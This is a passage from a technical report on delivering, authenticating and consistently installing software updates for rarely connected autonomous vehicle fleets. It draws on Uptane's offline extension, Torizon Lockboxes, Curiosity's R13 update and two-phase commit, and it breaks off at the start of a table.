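*ReLES-OTA* (Bhattacharjee, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to make these choices by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The method divides an image into 64-kilobyte blocks. At each step, the network picks the next block to rewrite and decides whether to save its old contents first. If an identical block exists, the patch contains a short copy instruction. Otherwise, it contains a difference computed with bsdiff, an open-source tool. Larger patches and greater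 memory use lower the reward.

Bhattacharjee and Shi discuss this work under the heading of scheduling, but the method orders the edits within one file and does not decide when any vehicle downloads. The experiments used versions of Alpine Linux, a small general-purpose operating system, as a stand-in for the software of one on-board computer. During training, memory use fell from about 6 MB to 3.5 MB for one pair of versions and from 3 MB to under 1 MB for another. The abstract claims better performance than open-source methods, but the results section gives no patch sizes and no comparison with bsdiff or any other tool, so an operator cannot estimate from the paper how much download time the method would save.

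### Delivery routes

| Route | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular | Vehicles that pass through good coverage for hours a week | Weak signal; many vehicles sharing one radio cell |
| Depot wireless or cable | Vehicles that return to a base | Too many downloads on the same night; vehicles that stay away |
| Satellite | Open country without cellular coverage | Blocked view of the sky; low data rate on simple links |
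| Cache at the work site | Many vehicles at one remote site | Missing or outdated files |
| Another vehicle | Sites with regular supply traffic | Few meetings between vehicles; an old or incomplete copy |
| Technician with a portable drive | Few vehicles, urgent fixes, isolated networks | Wrong package for the vehicle; results that never get back to the server |

Cellular downloads share capacity with each other and with other users' traffic. In a test by Andrade and colleagues, a single device downloading continuously for four hours used nearly all of a radio cell's capacity. Planners should therefore not assume that twenty trucks parked at the same mine gate will get 5 Mbit/s each.

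Depot connections are faster, but their capacity is also limited. At 100 Mbit/s, one vehicle downloads 10 GB in 13 minutes. The 700 nightly vehicles together need 7 TB, which requires a steady 1.9 Gbit/s over eight hours. A server in the depot has to download each package only once, so the bottleneck is likely to be the depot's wireless network. Cables at the charging points would reduce the load on it.

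Shoker and colleagues propose putting such servers at public charging stations. They tested the idea on a computer cluster that imitated a 5 Mbit/s cellular link and a 100 Mbit/s cable between station and vehicle. When the station already held all 100 MB of test updates, the download took about a fifth as long as it did over the cellular link. This speedup is smaller than the tenfold one mentioned in their abstract, and the cable is twenty times faster than the cellular link. However, their timings also include checking signatures and fetching the signed file descriptions, which still came over the cellular link. These steps would probably matter less for a 10 GB release.

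If the station lacked a file, it fetched the file over a 10 Mbit/s line, which was still faster than cellular. A cache at a mine with no outside line cannot do this, so staff have to load the right package for every type of vehicle on the site before the trucks come in.

Caches with a short radio range suit parked vehicles better than passing ones. In *Edge-Assisted Over-the-Air Software Updates* (2023), Bhattacharjee, Mahmood and colleagues sent neural networks of 47 to 175 MB from a roadside unit over distances of up to 21 metres. A truck passing such a unit at 30 km/h is within 21 metres for about five seconds. Even at 100 Mbit/s, it would receive only 63 MB in that time.

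A broadband satellite terminal with a clear view of the sky can receive a full release, but slower satellite links are only fast enough for something as small as a restriction message.

Researchers disagree about whether vehicles should pass updates to each other. The roadside design allows a vehicle to relay them to its neighbours. Bhattacharjee and Shi would share only noncritical data this way, and Shoker and colleagues avoid it because the vehicles would have to trust one another. Trust matters less if the receiving vehicle checks the signatures itself. A supply truck relaying an update can then still deliver an outdated copy or fail to deliver one, but it cannot alter the files unnoticed.

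Sending a technician is expensive but quick. Suppose one technician visits 10 vehicles a day, starting with the monthly vehicles whose next contact is furthest away. After 7.5 days, every monthly vehicle has either been visited or made contact on its own. If those contacts are long enough for the download, the average wait falls from 15 days to 3.75, and the group drives 75,000 km on the faulty release instead of 300,000 km.

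### The schedule as an optimisation problem

The operator knows roughly how far each vehicle drives in a day, which software version it last reported, how much free storage it has, and when it is usually connected or parked. The operator uses this to decide when each vehicle downloads the update, by which network route, and when it installs and activates the new software. The aim is to minimize dangerous driving on the old software without overloading the network or taking too many vehicles out of service at once.

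In mathematical form, let *A*ᵥ be the number of days between the completion of the fix and its activation on vehicle *v*. Let *w*ᵥ be the number of dangerous events to expect from that vehicle per day on the old software, which is its daily distance multiplied by the event rate. The operator minimises the sum of *w*ᵥ*A*ᵥ over all vehicles, within these limits:

- A vehicle receives data only while it has a link, and no faster than the link allows.
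- It must have room for the package, and must have received all of it before installation starts.
- The vehicles that share a radio cell, depot network or site gateway cannot together exceed its capacity.
- Activation must fall in a period when the vehicle is parked, empty and sufficiently charged.
- Only a certain number of vehicles may be out of service at once.

The objective in the roadside study by Bhattacharjee, Mahmood and colleagues is the sum of the delays between an update's arrival at the roadside unit and its receipt by each vehicle. This sum weights every vehicle equally, so a day's delay for a car in storage counts as much as a day's delay for a truck that works around the clock.

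Uncertainty about future connections makes the problem harder than the formula suggests. Autonomous vehicles have an advantage because their routes are usually known in advance. *Data Transmission Plan Adaptation Complementing Strategic Time Network Selection Connected Vehicles* (2017) explains that such a vehicle can look up the networks along its route on a connectivity map and plan its transfers accordingly. *Scheduling Vehicle Software Updates* (2023), a patent application aimed partly at heavy vehicles on work sites, uses the behaviour of similar vehicles to estimate how likely a vehicle is to be ready for an update in a given period. This would help with a newly arrived truck with no history of its own. An operator using such probabilities minimises the expected number of events and recalculates whenever a vehicle misses a contact.

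*Managing massive firmware-over-the-air updates for connected cars in cellular networks* (2017) is the best-known large study of such schedules. It came from the AT&T group that measured car connections, and it combined data on the load on each part of the network with the usage patterns of a million cars. According to *Facilitation of Efficient Software Downloads for Vehicles*, a short description of the method, the researchers sorted cars into groups such as commuters and weekend drivers. They applied simple rules to the groups that hardly affected the network and used computationally intensive optimisation only for the groups that strained it.

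In simulation, the method cut the median delay before a download started by 48% and the load in busy cells by up to 37%, compared with random, uncontrolled downloads. The number of cars that failed to complete the update fell by only 10% (for example, from 50 in a thousand to 45). Random downloading is a weak baseline, and the simulated cars had human drivers and 3G- and 4G-era modems. A good schedule spreads the load, but it cannot do much for a car that is rarely connected.

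### Whether rarely seen vehicles should go first

Suppose two trucks reach a mine's gateway at the same time, and the link can complete only one download before both leave. One truck will be back tomorrow and the other in 30 days. Updating the second truck first reduces driving on the faulty release, because it would cover another 6,000 km before its next chance to update, compared with 200 km for the first. Andrade and colleagues likewise expect an operator with limited time for an update campaign to give priority to the cars that rarely appear.

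The objection is that these vehicles are the worst place to try new software. If the release has a fault of its own, a truck that has left coverage may run it for a month before the operator can learn of the problem or withdraw the release. The concern is realistic, since Waymo's school bus fault was introduced by one of the company's own software releases.

Because download and activation are separate steps, the operator can let vehicles that rarely connect download a release early without making them the first to run it. Suppose the operator wants to watch a release on nightly vehicles for seven days before others use it. About 23 of the 100 monthly vehicles make contact in that week. If the server withholds the release from them, they wait another 30 days and together drive another 140,000 km on the old software. If they download it at once and activate it at the end of the week, they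 drive about 16,000 km on the old software before activation.

The operator still needs a way to stop the activation if the trial goes badly. A truck that can receive short broadcasts can keep the release dormant until it receives a signed message confirming that activation is safe. A truck without such a receiver has to use a timer to activate the release before its next contact, and it may run a release that the operator has already withdrawn. Waiting for that contact can be better if a restriction already removes most of the danger from the old fault.

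### How NASA updated the Curiosity rover

NASA faces an extreme version of this problem with Curiosity, a rover that has been on Mars since 2012. Nobody can install an update in person from a portable drive, and a failed update could end the mission. *Six Years and 184 Tickets*, by Holloway, Denison and colleagues, recalls how a software patch ended the Viking 1 mission by overwriting the program the lander needed to communicate with Earth. The paper explains how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) prepared R13, Curiosity's latest full release.

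The R13 image was almost 22 MB. A vehicle with a 5 Mbit/s link would download that in 35 seconds, but the team could not send it to Mars in one go, so it planned to compress the image and split it into about 50 files. Each file could go directly to the rover or through a Mars orbiter during one of the orbiter's regular contacts. The rover would keep running as before until every file had arrived and the team was ready to proceed.

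The team planned to turn off the rover's payload and make the switch in four steps. The rover has four memory zones that can each hold one complete image, and it starts from the pair the team has selected.

1. Save R13 in one zone of the unused pair and a copy of the old version, R12, in the other.
2. Load R13 into temporary memory and restart, which tries it out without changing the selected pair.
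3. Select the pair that holds both versions, so that the rover starts R13 first and falls back on R12 if that fails.
4. Replace the remaining copy of R12 in that pair with R13.

The Curiosity team paused science and imaging on 3 April 2023 and completed the update on 7 April, according to JPL's *NASA’s Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade* (2023). JPL reports about 180 changes, but Holloway and colleagues count 184 proposals, of which 109 went into the release.

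This caution followed a problem with an earlier update. In November 2013, Curiosity's first switch to version 11 of its software led to an unintended reboot and a return to version 10, according to JPL's *Curiosity Team Upgrades Software, Checks Wheel Wear* (2013). A later attempt succeeded, and the switch took about a week.

Each small patch also made Curiosity harder to maintain. The last full release before R13 dated from January 2015, and engineers had since added patches that the rover had to reapply at every start. The team also had to test these patches in combination. Merging them into one image was among the main reasons for R13. A fleet operator who sends only small fixes for years can expect similar trouble, especially if vehicles miss different ones.

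A fleet operator cannot copy the whole procedure. *Building a lifeboat*, which describes an earlier repair of Curiosity's backup computer, lists backups, fallback plans and gradual installation among the usual safeguards, with people on Earth checking the results between steps. An operator can build backups and gradual installation into every truck, but cannot give each of 100 trucks a week of expert attention.

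## Checking that an update is genuine and current without a server

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the file is the latest release. Suppose release 10 contains a dangerous fault and release 11 corrects it. The manufacturer signed both, and the signature on release 10 remains valid after engineers find the fault. A vehicle that checks only signatures will install release 10 from an old portable drive just as it would install release 11.

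Attackers can leave a vehicle running outdated software without forging an update. In a rollback attack, they get the vehicle to install an old version with known faults. In a freeze attack, they keep it on its present version by hiding newer ones. A technician who mistakenly uses a drive holding last month's update can do the same damage as a rollback attack.

A vehicle can resist rollback by storing the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower, though the operator then needs a separate procedure for returning to an older release. Freeze attacks are harder to stop because the vehicle has no record of a version it was never notified of. The usual defence is to put an expiry date on the signed files that describe the current software. If those files expire before new ones arrive, that may indicate an attack. But a truck at a mine without coverage also receives no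 new files, so an expired file there is not evidence of an attack.

### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, splits the authority to issue software between two servers, called repositories. The Image repository holds the released images and signed descriptions of them. People sign those descriptions every few weeks with keys kept off the server, and suppliers can sign for the parts they make. The Director repository chooses the images for each vehicle. It automatically writes new metadata for every request, so its signing keys have to be on the server, where an intruder could use them.

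A vehicle that runs all the checks installs an image only if both repositories describe it the same way. An intruder in the Director can therefore send the vehicle a genuine image that is wrong for it, but cannot add malicious software.

Both repositories use the same four roles. Each role has its own signing keys and produces one kind of metadata file. Each image description in a Targets file includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.

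| Role | Contents of its file | Suggested life in the Director |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that vehicles should trust for every role | About a year |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | About a day |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each Targets file | About a day |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest Snapshot file | About a day |

The Root keys matter most, because whoever controls them can replace all the other keys. In an example from Uptane's guidance, at least five of eight administrators must sign each new Root file.

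In full verification, an on-board computer checks the files from both repositories and compares them. The vehicle's gateway computer, which Uptane calls the Primary, must always use full verification. Computers with little memory or processing power may use partial verification, which can be as simple as checking the Director's Targets file. An attacker who has the Director's Targets key and can send messages on the vehicle's internal network can make a computer that uses partial verification install anything. That computer may be a small brake controller, where a false update could kill someone. Computers that use partial verification also don't read Root files, so they have no secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

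### Why the normal exchange needs a connection

In a normal update, the vehicle sends the Director a signed manifest of its installed versions. The Director determines which images the vehicle needs and signs new metadata for it. The vehicle checks the metadata, installs the images and sends a new manifest with the result. Because the Director's reply depends on the vehicle's first message, neither a one-way broadcast nor a portable drive can replace this exchange.

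An operator could instead guess what the manifest would contain and put ready-made Director metadata on a drive. *Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021), which defines Uptane's offline extension, describes this as possible in principle but difficult in practice. Each drive would work for only one vehicle, and the guess would be wrong if a workshop had replaced one of the vehicle's computers. The metadata could also expire before the drive arrives. If the operator prepares the drive on Monday morning with metadata that is valid for one day, and the technician reaches the mine on Wednesday, the vehicle will refuse the update.

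The one-day limit also affects vehicles that do connect. A vehicle that needs five weekly connections to download a release has to fetch new metadata each time. If it finishes the download on Friday and installs on Monday, all its computers should check the metadata on Friday. If the Primary doesn't send the files to the other computers until Monday, they will find that the metadata has expired.

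Extending the Director's limit to 30 days would help the 100 vehicles in the example fleet that connect monthly, but it would also let an attacker hide a new release for up to 30 days from the 700 that connect every night. The offline extension, PURE-2, avoids this by giving offline updates their own metadata with separate expiry dates.

### What an offline bundle contains

PURE-2 adds two kinds of file to the Director. The offline list (Offline-update Snapshot metadata) gives the current version number of every approved offline update. An instruction file (Offline-update Targets metadata) lists the images in one update and can specify which type of computer each is for. The instruction file does not have to name individual vehicles, so one drive can update every vehicle of the same build.

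The complete bundle on the drive contains:

- every Root file from both repositories, starting with version 1
- the Image repository's latest Snapshot and Targets files
- the offline list
- one instruction file
- all the images that the instruction file names

A simpler design would put only the Image repository's metadata on the drive and let the technician choose the images. Oster and Wise rejected it partly because manufacturers often keep old, vulnerable images in that repository for vehicles that still run them. The metadata for those images remains valid, so a technician could install a vulnerable image. The technician would also have to judge which images work together.

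PURE-2 does not specify when a vehicle should accept a bundle. A manufacturer could require a diagnostic tool to unlock bundle installation first. Oster and Wise recommend caution, because an attacker who can reach the drive port could otherwise install an unwanted bundle that has not yet expired.

### The order of checks

A computer that performs full verification goes through the bundle in nine steps.

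1. It establishes the current time, or the latest time that a trusted source has confirmed.
2. It reads any newer Director Root files, to learn which keys to trust.
3. If the bundle's offline list is newer than the stored one, it checks the list's signature and expiry date, and that no version number has gone down. Otherwise it keeps the stored list.
4. It checks that the instruction file has the version number given in the list, a valid signature and an unexpired date, and that it names at most one image for this computer.
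5. It may stop here if there is nothing new to install.
6. It reads any newer Image Root files.
7. If the bundle's Image Snapshot file is newer than the stored one, it checks the signature and that no Targets file has vanished from it. It normally ignores the expiry date.
8. It checks the version, signature and expiry date of each newer Image Targets file.
9. It checks that the instruction file and the Image Targets file give the same size, hash and other required details for each image.

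Step 7 skips the expiry check because Image Snapshot files often expire sooner than an offline bundle should. An attacker could therefore supply an outdated Image Snapshot file, as long as it is no older than the one the vehicle already has. The accompanying Targets file must still be unexpired, which limits how old the information can be.

Oster and Wise also state the result as five conditions for accepting an instruction file:

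- The file has not expired.
- The latest offline list that the vehicle holds has not expired.
- That list names the file with exactly this version number.
- The file has enough signatures from the keys in the latest Director Root file that the vehicle holds.
- The latest Image Targets metadata that the vehicle holds includes every image in the file.

The procedure and the conditions conflict on one point. Suppose a vehicle reads a bundle on day 5, stores its list and postpones the installation because its battery is low. On day 20, the technician inserts the same drive again. The list on the drive is no newer than the stored one, so step 3 skips it without rechecking the expiry date. The conditions require the vehicle to refuse the bundle if the list has expired by then. Programmers should follow the conditions and check the stored list's expiry date every time.

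### Late bundles and withdrawn releases

Suppose the operator of the example fleet makes a bundle on day 0 containing list 18, which expires on day 14 and names version 5 of the instruction file. The instruction file is valid for 60 days. The technician is delayed and reaches a truck on day 20. The truck last made contact before day 0 and holds list 17, so it reads list 18, finds that it has expired and refuses the update.

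The same bundle works on day 20 if the truck already holds a newer, unexpired list that still names version 5. Suppose the truck received list 21 during a brief contact on day 16. If that list names version 5, the truck ignores the old list on the drive and accepts the instruction file. If it names version 6, the truck refuses version 5. If the instruction file had also expired on day 14, the truck would refuse it even with a newer list.

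A list with a few entries is only about a kilobyte, so a 1,000-bit-per-second link can deliver it in about eight seconds. An operator could leave a bundle at a remote site and renew it by sending new lists over a slow satellite link. PURE-2 describes lists arriving in a normal online update or another bundle, so broadcasting them would extend the design. Doing so need not weaken the check, because the vehicle still verifies the list's signature.

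Withdrawing a release is less reliable. Suppose engineers find a fault on day 3 and the operator publishes list 19, which no longer includes the release. A truck that connects on day 4 receives list 19 and rejects the update on the drive. A truck that has not connected by day 12 still holds list 17. List 18 on the drive is newer, unexpired and correctly signed, so the truck installs the withdrawn release.

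From day 14, the expiry date prevents further installations. But a technician who updates ten vehicles a day at an isolated site could install the withdrawn release on about 100 vehicles between day 3 and day 14. A telephone call to the office each morning would prevent most of these installations.

### Two weeks or a year

Oster and Wise suggest that the list could expire after two weeks if professional technicians download new bundles often, and after a year or more if the manufacturer sends drives directly to customers. The table shows how the expiry period affects a release that the operator withdraws on day 3. The 35-day limit, added as an example, leaves five days' margin for a monthly visit.

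| Life of the list and instruction file | New bundles needed per year | How long a vehicle without news may still install the withdrawn release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 11 days |
| 35 days | 10 or 11 | 32 days |
| 365 days | 1 | 362 days |

A short bundle life also creates a safety risk, because a vehicle that refuses a late bundle keeps its old software. Suppose a technician reaches ten trucks with an expired bundle and needs a week to return with a new one. The trucks drive another 14,000 km on the old release. Suppose also that the operator withdraws one release in 50 for a dangerous fault, and that the trucks would run such a release for 30 days before the next correction. They would drive 60,000 km on the faulty release, which averages 1,200 km per bundle across all 50.

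If the old release has a similarly dangerous fault, refusing the late bundle therefore does more harm than accepting it. If the old release is safe and the update only adds features, refusing it does little harm, so an early expiry date is better. Each instruction file has its own expiry date, so the operator can set a later date for urgent fixes and an earlier one for routine updates. The single offline list covers all the files, so it has to stay valid long enough for the urgent fixes.

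### Torizon's Lockbox

Torizon, a system for updating embedded Linux devices, implements this method. Its offline bundle, called a Lockbox, derives from PURE-2, according to Toradex's *Secure Offline Updates Overview*. The customer selects the software online, and Torizon's servers sign the instructions. The customer then downloads the bundle to a USB stick or SD card and plugs that into the device.

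The device must already hold the repositories' public keys, and someone must switch on offline updates, which are off by default. Toradex's *How to Use Secure Offline Updates with Torizon OS* explains that a standard Lockbox contains the complete software because the device's current software is unknown to the server. A smaller differential Lockbox works only on a device running one specific earlier system. The overview lists network volumes among the possible media, but the instructions support only local USB sticks and SD cards, so a mine could not rely on a shared network drive to update all its trucks. The server receives no report of the result.

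A bundle can expire long before the date its maker intended. *Upstream metadata expiry breaks lockboxes?* (bw908, 2023) describes a Torizon customer's Lockboxes that were meant to last a year but stopped working within weeks because the Image Targets file inside had expired. Toradex traced the problem to its programming interface, which, unlike its web page, did not extend that file's expiry date when creating a Lockbox. Staff also confirmed that devices ignore the expiry of the Image Snapshot file, as PURE-2 recommends.

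The problem returned in another form a year later. On 10 July 2024, bw908 built a Lockbox set to expire after one year. The latest Director Root file in it expired just 45 days later, on 24 August, and devices that had received no newer one then refused the Lockbox. Toradex changed its servers and its download tool so that new Lockboxes would include a Root file with enough time left before it expired.

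A bundle therefore lasts only until the earliest of several expiry dates, and the five conditions do not cover the Root files' dates. Default settings can cause the same problem elsewhere. HERE Technologies' *Manage metadata expiry dates* lists default lifetimes of 365 days for Root metadata and 31 days for Targets metadata, counted from the last change. If Root last changed eleven months ago, a new bundle expires in about a month, even if the operator gives it a later date. The tool that builds a bundle should calculate the earliest date and print it on the label.

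Rollback protection can also surprise users. In *Lockboxes not valid after a*, a customer called mnano found that a device refused an older Lockbox after installing a newer test version. Toradex staff explained that the device now held newer security metadata, so the customer had to download the older Lockbox again. They advised doing this after any change to the account's Lockboxes. This is stricter than PURE-2, which accepts an older bundle as long as the newer list names the same version of its instruction file. An operator using Torizon should still refresh all its drives together, or installing from one may make the device reject the Lockbox on another.

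The list can grow too large because the file has a maximum size and every Lockbox name stays in it, even after the customer revokes the Lockbox. Staff warned that hundreds of separate Lockboxes would be a problem and knew of one customer who had reached the limit. They recommended updating an existing Lockbox under the same name wherever possible. A fleet that created a new Lockbox for each release, with four releases a year, would need only 80 names over 20 years, but creating one for each vehicle would fill the list quickly.

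### Keeping time without a network

Expiry dates protect a vehicle only if it has the correct date. If a computer does not have the current time, PURE-2 allows it to use the latest time confirmed by a trusted source. Suppose the truck in the example has no running clock and last received a confirmed time ten days before the operator made the bundle. On day 20 it still uses that time as the current time, so it accepts the bundle that a truck with a working clock would refuse.

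A disconnected vehicle needs a clock with its own battery and a protected record of the latest time it has seen, because power loss and resets are greater dangers than drift. Drift is rarely a problem, since a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than a minute after 30 days, which hardly matters for a two-week expiry.

A clock that runs ahead causes the opposite failure, in which the device rejects valid metadata. In *Offline lockbox failing*, the user MikeHA could not install a Lockbox because the device reported expired Root metadata, although the latest Root file was still valid. MikeHA tried new Lockboxes, another version of the download tool and a fresh system installation before finding that the device's clock was wrong, probably because of an earlier reset. An error message that included the device's date would have made the cause much easier to find.

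Uptane recommends getting the time from an authenticated network source, which a truck at a mine may be unable to reach. GPS time is available there, but the Uptane guidance advises against treating it as secure because attackers can easily fake civilian GPS signals. An operator could still use it as a warning, with the truck set to request a technician if GPS time and its own clock differ by several minutes.

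A technician can also bring a signed time message on the diagnostic tool. A day-old message sets the truck's clock a day slow, which is acceptable with a two-week expiry. Uptane computers reject any time earlier than one they have already accepted under the same key, so an attacker cannot use an old message to turn the clock back. A false time far in the future is worse, because the vehicle treats all its metadata as expired. To recover, the operator has to replace the time source's key, after which the computers reset their clocks.

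### What formal analysis has found

Formal analysis uses software to search a mathematical model of a system for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to version 2.1 of Uptane. It tests eight rules, such as "never install an older image", against attackers with different levels of access, and concentrates on computers that use partial verification.

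The researchers proved that no attack is possible in their model for 14 combinations of rule and attacker. In particular, if the manufacturer uses Uptane's optional protections, an attacker who controls only the connections outside the vehicle cannot make it install a forged or older image. They also found 11 weaknesses, six of them new.

One freeze attack works without stolen keys. The attacker blocks the messages that carry the current time and resends old metadata. The standard did not make clear whether a computer should stop the update if it receives no valid time. If the computer continues with the most recent time it received, the old metadata still appears valid. If the vehicle is already out of contact and has no running clock, the attacker doesn't need to block anything.

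Another weakness allows rollback without stolen keys if the manufacturer has omitted two optional protections: giving metadata a new version number whenever its contents change, and including image version numbers in the Targets file. An operator can prevent this by requiring both.

Exploiting a third weakness requires access to the vehicle's internal network and the Director's Targets key. With these, an attacker can install malicious software on a computer that uses partial verification, because that computer never checks the Image repository. Earlier work assumed the attacker would also need the Image repository's keys.

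Uptane's standards body accepted the findings. By the time of publication, version 2.1 had fixed two weaknesses that let attackers send the Director old reports of a vehicle's installed software. Work on the freeze attack was still under way. The proofs cover the design of the online exchange, but not PURE-2 or mistakes in a manufacturer's code.

In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) verified that a different system, UniSUF, meets requirements such as keeping software secret and preventing a return to old versions. But they assumed that every computer has access to the correct time and that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited period. Both assumptions may fail for a vehicle that is disconnected for a month, so the result offers little reassurance about offline updates. Their review of earlier work is more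 relevant because it describes tests by Kirk and colleagues in which freeze attacks became feasible when an Uptane implementation left out expiry checks.

### Changing keys while vehicles are away

If someone steals a signing key, the operator publishes a new Root file that replaces the key. A disconnected vehicle keeps trusting the stolen key until it receives that file, which takes up to 30 days in the example fleet. During that time, a thief with the offline-update keys can sign instruction files that the monthly vehicles accept. Full verification limits the thief to images that the Image repository still lists as genuine, but those may include old images with known faults.

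The bundle contains every Root file so that vehicles can catch up after a long absence. A vehicle with Root version 2 uses the keys in that file to check version 3, then uses version 3 to check version 4, and so on. The intermediate files may have expired, but the latest must still be valid.

A drive that brings new keys but no new software may fail to replace the Image repository's keys. Under PURE-2, a vehicle with nothing to install may stop at step 5, before it reads the new Image Root file in step 6. The online procedure has a similar gap, so Uptane recommends sending at least one computer a dummy update that changes only the version number. The same remedy should work on a drive.

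Computers with partial verification do not read Root files, so if the Director's keys are stolen, Uptane recommends bringing the vehicles in for a manual update and a safety inspection. At a remote site, a technician would have to go to the trucks instead.

### Changing the signature algorithm

If the signature algorithm becomes unsafe, the operator has to change it on every vehicle, because replacing a key is not enough. It is worth working out in advance how long that would take.

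Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist future quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. According to *Post Quantum Support in the upcoming 26.04 LTS*, the US standards agency NIST published its first such standards in 2024. One of them is the signature algorithm ML-DSA. Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) reports that a new internet specification defines how to write ML-DSA signatures in two common data formats.

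A vehicle must be able to check the new signatures before it can depend on them. The operator could make the change in four steps.

1. Send a release, signed with the old algorithm, that adds the new algorithm to the on-board computers.
2. After vehicles activate it, send them a new Root file that lists keys for the new algorithm and carries signatures from both the old and new keys.
3. Sign all other metadata with both algorithms while some vehicles still trust only the old keys.
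4. Stop using the old algorithm once every vehicle has the new Root file.

A vehicle that connects once a month may receive the release that adds the new algorithm on day 30, activate it after leaving coverage, and receive the new Root file only on day 60. A technician can complete both steps in one visit but needs two bundles. The first bundle, which adds the algorithm, must not contain the new Root file, because the vehicle could not yet check all of that file's signatures and would refuse the update. PURE-2 requires each bundle to include the latest Root file, so the operator has to make the first bundle before publishing the new Root file. The first bundle's expiry date must then leave enough time for it to reach the last vehicle.

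If attackers learn to forge the old signatures before every vehicle has switched to the new ones, they can produce false Root files for the remaining vehicles. Full verification would not protect those vehicles, because the attackers could imitate both repositories. The operator should first update the vehicles that stay disconnected longest, and disable unattended installation from portable drives until every vehicle has switched.

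Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature in the NIST standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve signature. This makes little difference to a 10 GB release, but the 100-byte restriction message described earlier would grow to about 2.5 kilobytes. At 1,000 bits a second, it would take 20 seconds to send instead of one. Some small on-board computers may need replacement parts because they lack the memory to check such signatures. Others need them because their signature check is in permanent memory that no update can change.

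## Installing one consistent release on all on-board computers

After checking that an update is genuine, a vehicle has to install it on several computers, and any of these installations can fail. If only some succeed, the vehicle can be more dangerous than if it had missed the update altogether, because engineers tested the old release as a set but probably never tested the mixture of old and new.

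Suppose release 10 measures the distance to an obstacle from the roof sensor, and release 11 measures it from the front bumper, two metres further forward. If the perception computer fails to update, the planner, now on release 11, receives distances that are two metres too long. When it plans to stop 1.5 metres short of the obstacle, the vehicle hits it. No error message appears, because the distances arrive on time and in the right format. A change of format is less dangerous, since the receiving computer can reject a message it cannot read.

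A missing map entry can cause the same silent error. For example, the new planner might find no road closures in an old map and treat every road as open.

Suppose each vehicle in the example fleet has eight computers that must run the same release, and each computer updates successfully 99.5% of the time. If failures are independent, all eight updates succeed in 0.995⁸, or 96.1%, of vehicles. The other 3.9%, or 39 vehicles, end up with a mix of releases. In practice, a flat battery may stop several computers at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer vehicles, so 3.9% is close to the upper limit for this failure rate.

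If each of eight computers can run either of two releases, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. Engineers have perhaps tested only two of them, all old and all new. A third release raises the number of combinations to 6,561.

A stock-trading failure in 2012 shows what can happen when an update misses one computer. That July, the American broker Knight Capital installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders over 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

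### Which versions fit together

Before installation, the server or the vehicle must confirm that the new images are compatible. In Uptane's terms, an image has a dependency if it needs particular images on other computers, and a conflict if it cannot work alongside particular others. Finding a set that satisfies all these rules can be very hard. With 40 computers and five available versions for each, there are about 10²⁸ possible sets, and no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case. Checking an already chosen set is easy, since if the rules concern pairs of computers, there are only 780 pairs to look up.

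By default, the Director chooses the combination of software to install, so an intruder who broke into it could pick a harmful one. Uptane's guidance also describes having the more capable on-board computers check the Director's choice against the Image repository's metadata.

This second check is particularly useful for disconnected vehicles. Suppose the server sent release 11 to a truck and has received no report since, and the planner of release 12 conflicts with the brake software of release 10. If the brake computer failed to install release 11, it is still running release 10, and installing the new planner would create the conflict. In an online update, the truck sends its manifest first, so the server can detect the conflict. A portable drive carries images that were chosen in advance, so the truck has to compare them with its installed versions itself. Putting images for all eight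 computers on the drive avoids most of this problem, because the final set no longer depends on what the truck had before, although all eight installations still have to succeed.

### Two storage slots

On-board computers usually keep their software in flash memory, where a computer must erase a whole block before it can write to any part of it. *Cybersecurity of Firmware Updates* (Bielawski, Gaynier and colleagues, 2020), a report for NHTSA, describes the usual update procedure. To save memory, the computer erases its old software and writes the new software into the same space. If the power fails before it finishes, the computer has no working application. Its bootloader, the small program that starts the computer and loads new software, can try again if it is intact. If the bootloader is damaged too, the computer may be "bricked" and have to be replaced.

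A computer with two storage slots keeps its old version during the update:

1. It writes the new image to slot B while it runs the old one from slot A.
2. It checks the contents of slot B against the signed hash.
3. It changes a small record that tells the bootloader which slot to start from.
4. It restarts from slot B. If that fails several times, the bootloader goes back to slot A.

The version changes at step 3, so this step must survive a power cut. The computer can write a new record, with a serial number and a checksum, next to the old one. The bootloader uses the newest record with a correct checksum. If the power fails before the write finishes, the new record is invalid and the computer starts from slot A as before.

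Two slots require twice the memory of one. Bielawski and colleagues explain that most flash memory cannot read from a partition while it erases or writes any block there. A computer can therefore install an update during a drive only if its two slots are in separate partitions or it runs its software from other memory.

Keeping two software slots, A and B, on each computer protects the individual computers but not the vehicle as a whole. If seven computers switch to slot B and the eighth goes back to slot A, all eight are running, but not on the same release.

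### Two-phase commit

Databases have a similar problem when a payment must change the accounts at both banks or neither. The usual solution is two-phase commit, in which one computer acts as coordinator. In a vehicle, the gateway would be the coordinator, and an update would have four steps.

1. Prepare: the gateway sends every computer the identifier of one release. Each computer writes its new image to the spare slot and checks it.
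2. Vote: each computer answers yes or no. Before it answers yes, it records in permanent storage that it is ready. From then on it must be able to start either version, but it may not choose between them on its own.
3. Commit: if all eight answer yes, the gateway writes this decision to its own permanent storage and then orders every computer to switch. If one answers no, or fails to answer in time, the gateway cancels the update and all of them keep the old version.
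4. Confirm: each computer switches slots, restarts, runs its tests and reports back. The gateway closes the update when it has all eight reports.

Only the switch requires the vehicle to be parked, with enough charge to change to the new release and, if necessary, back again.

The table follows a power cut at different moments of an update from release 10 to release 11.

| When the power fails | State of the vehicle | After the restart |
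|---|---|---|
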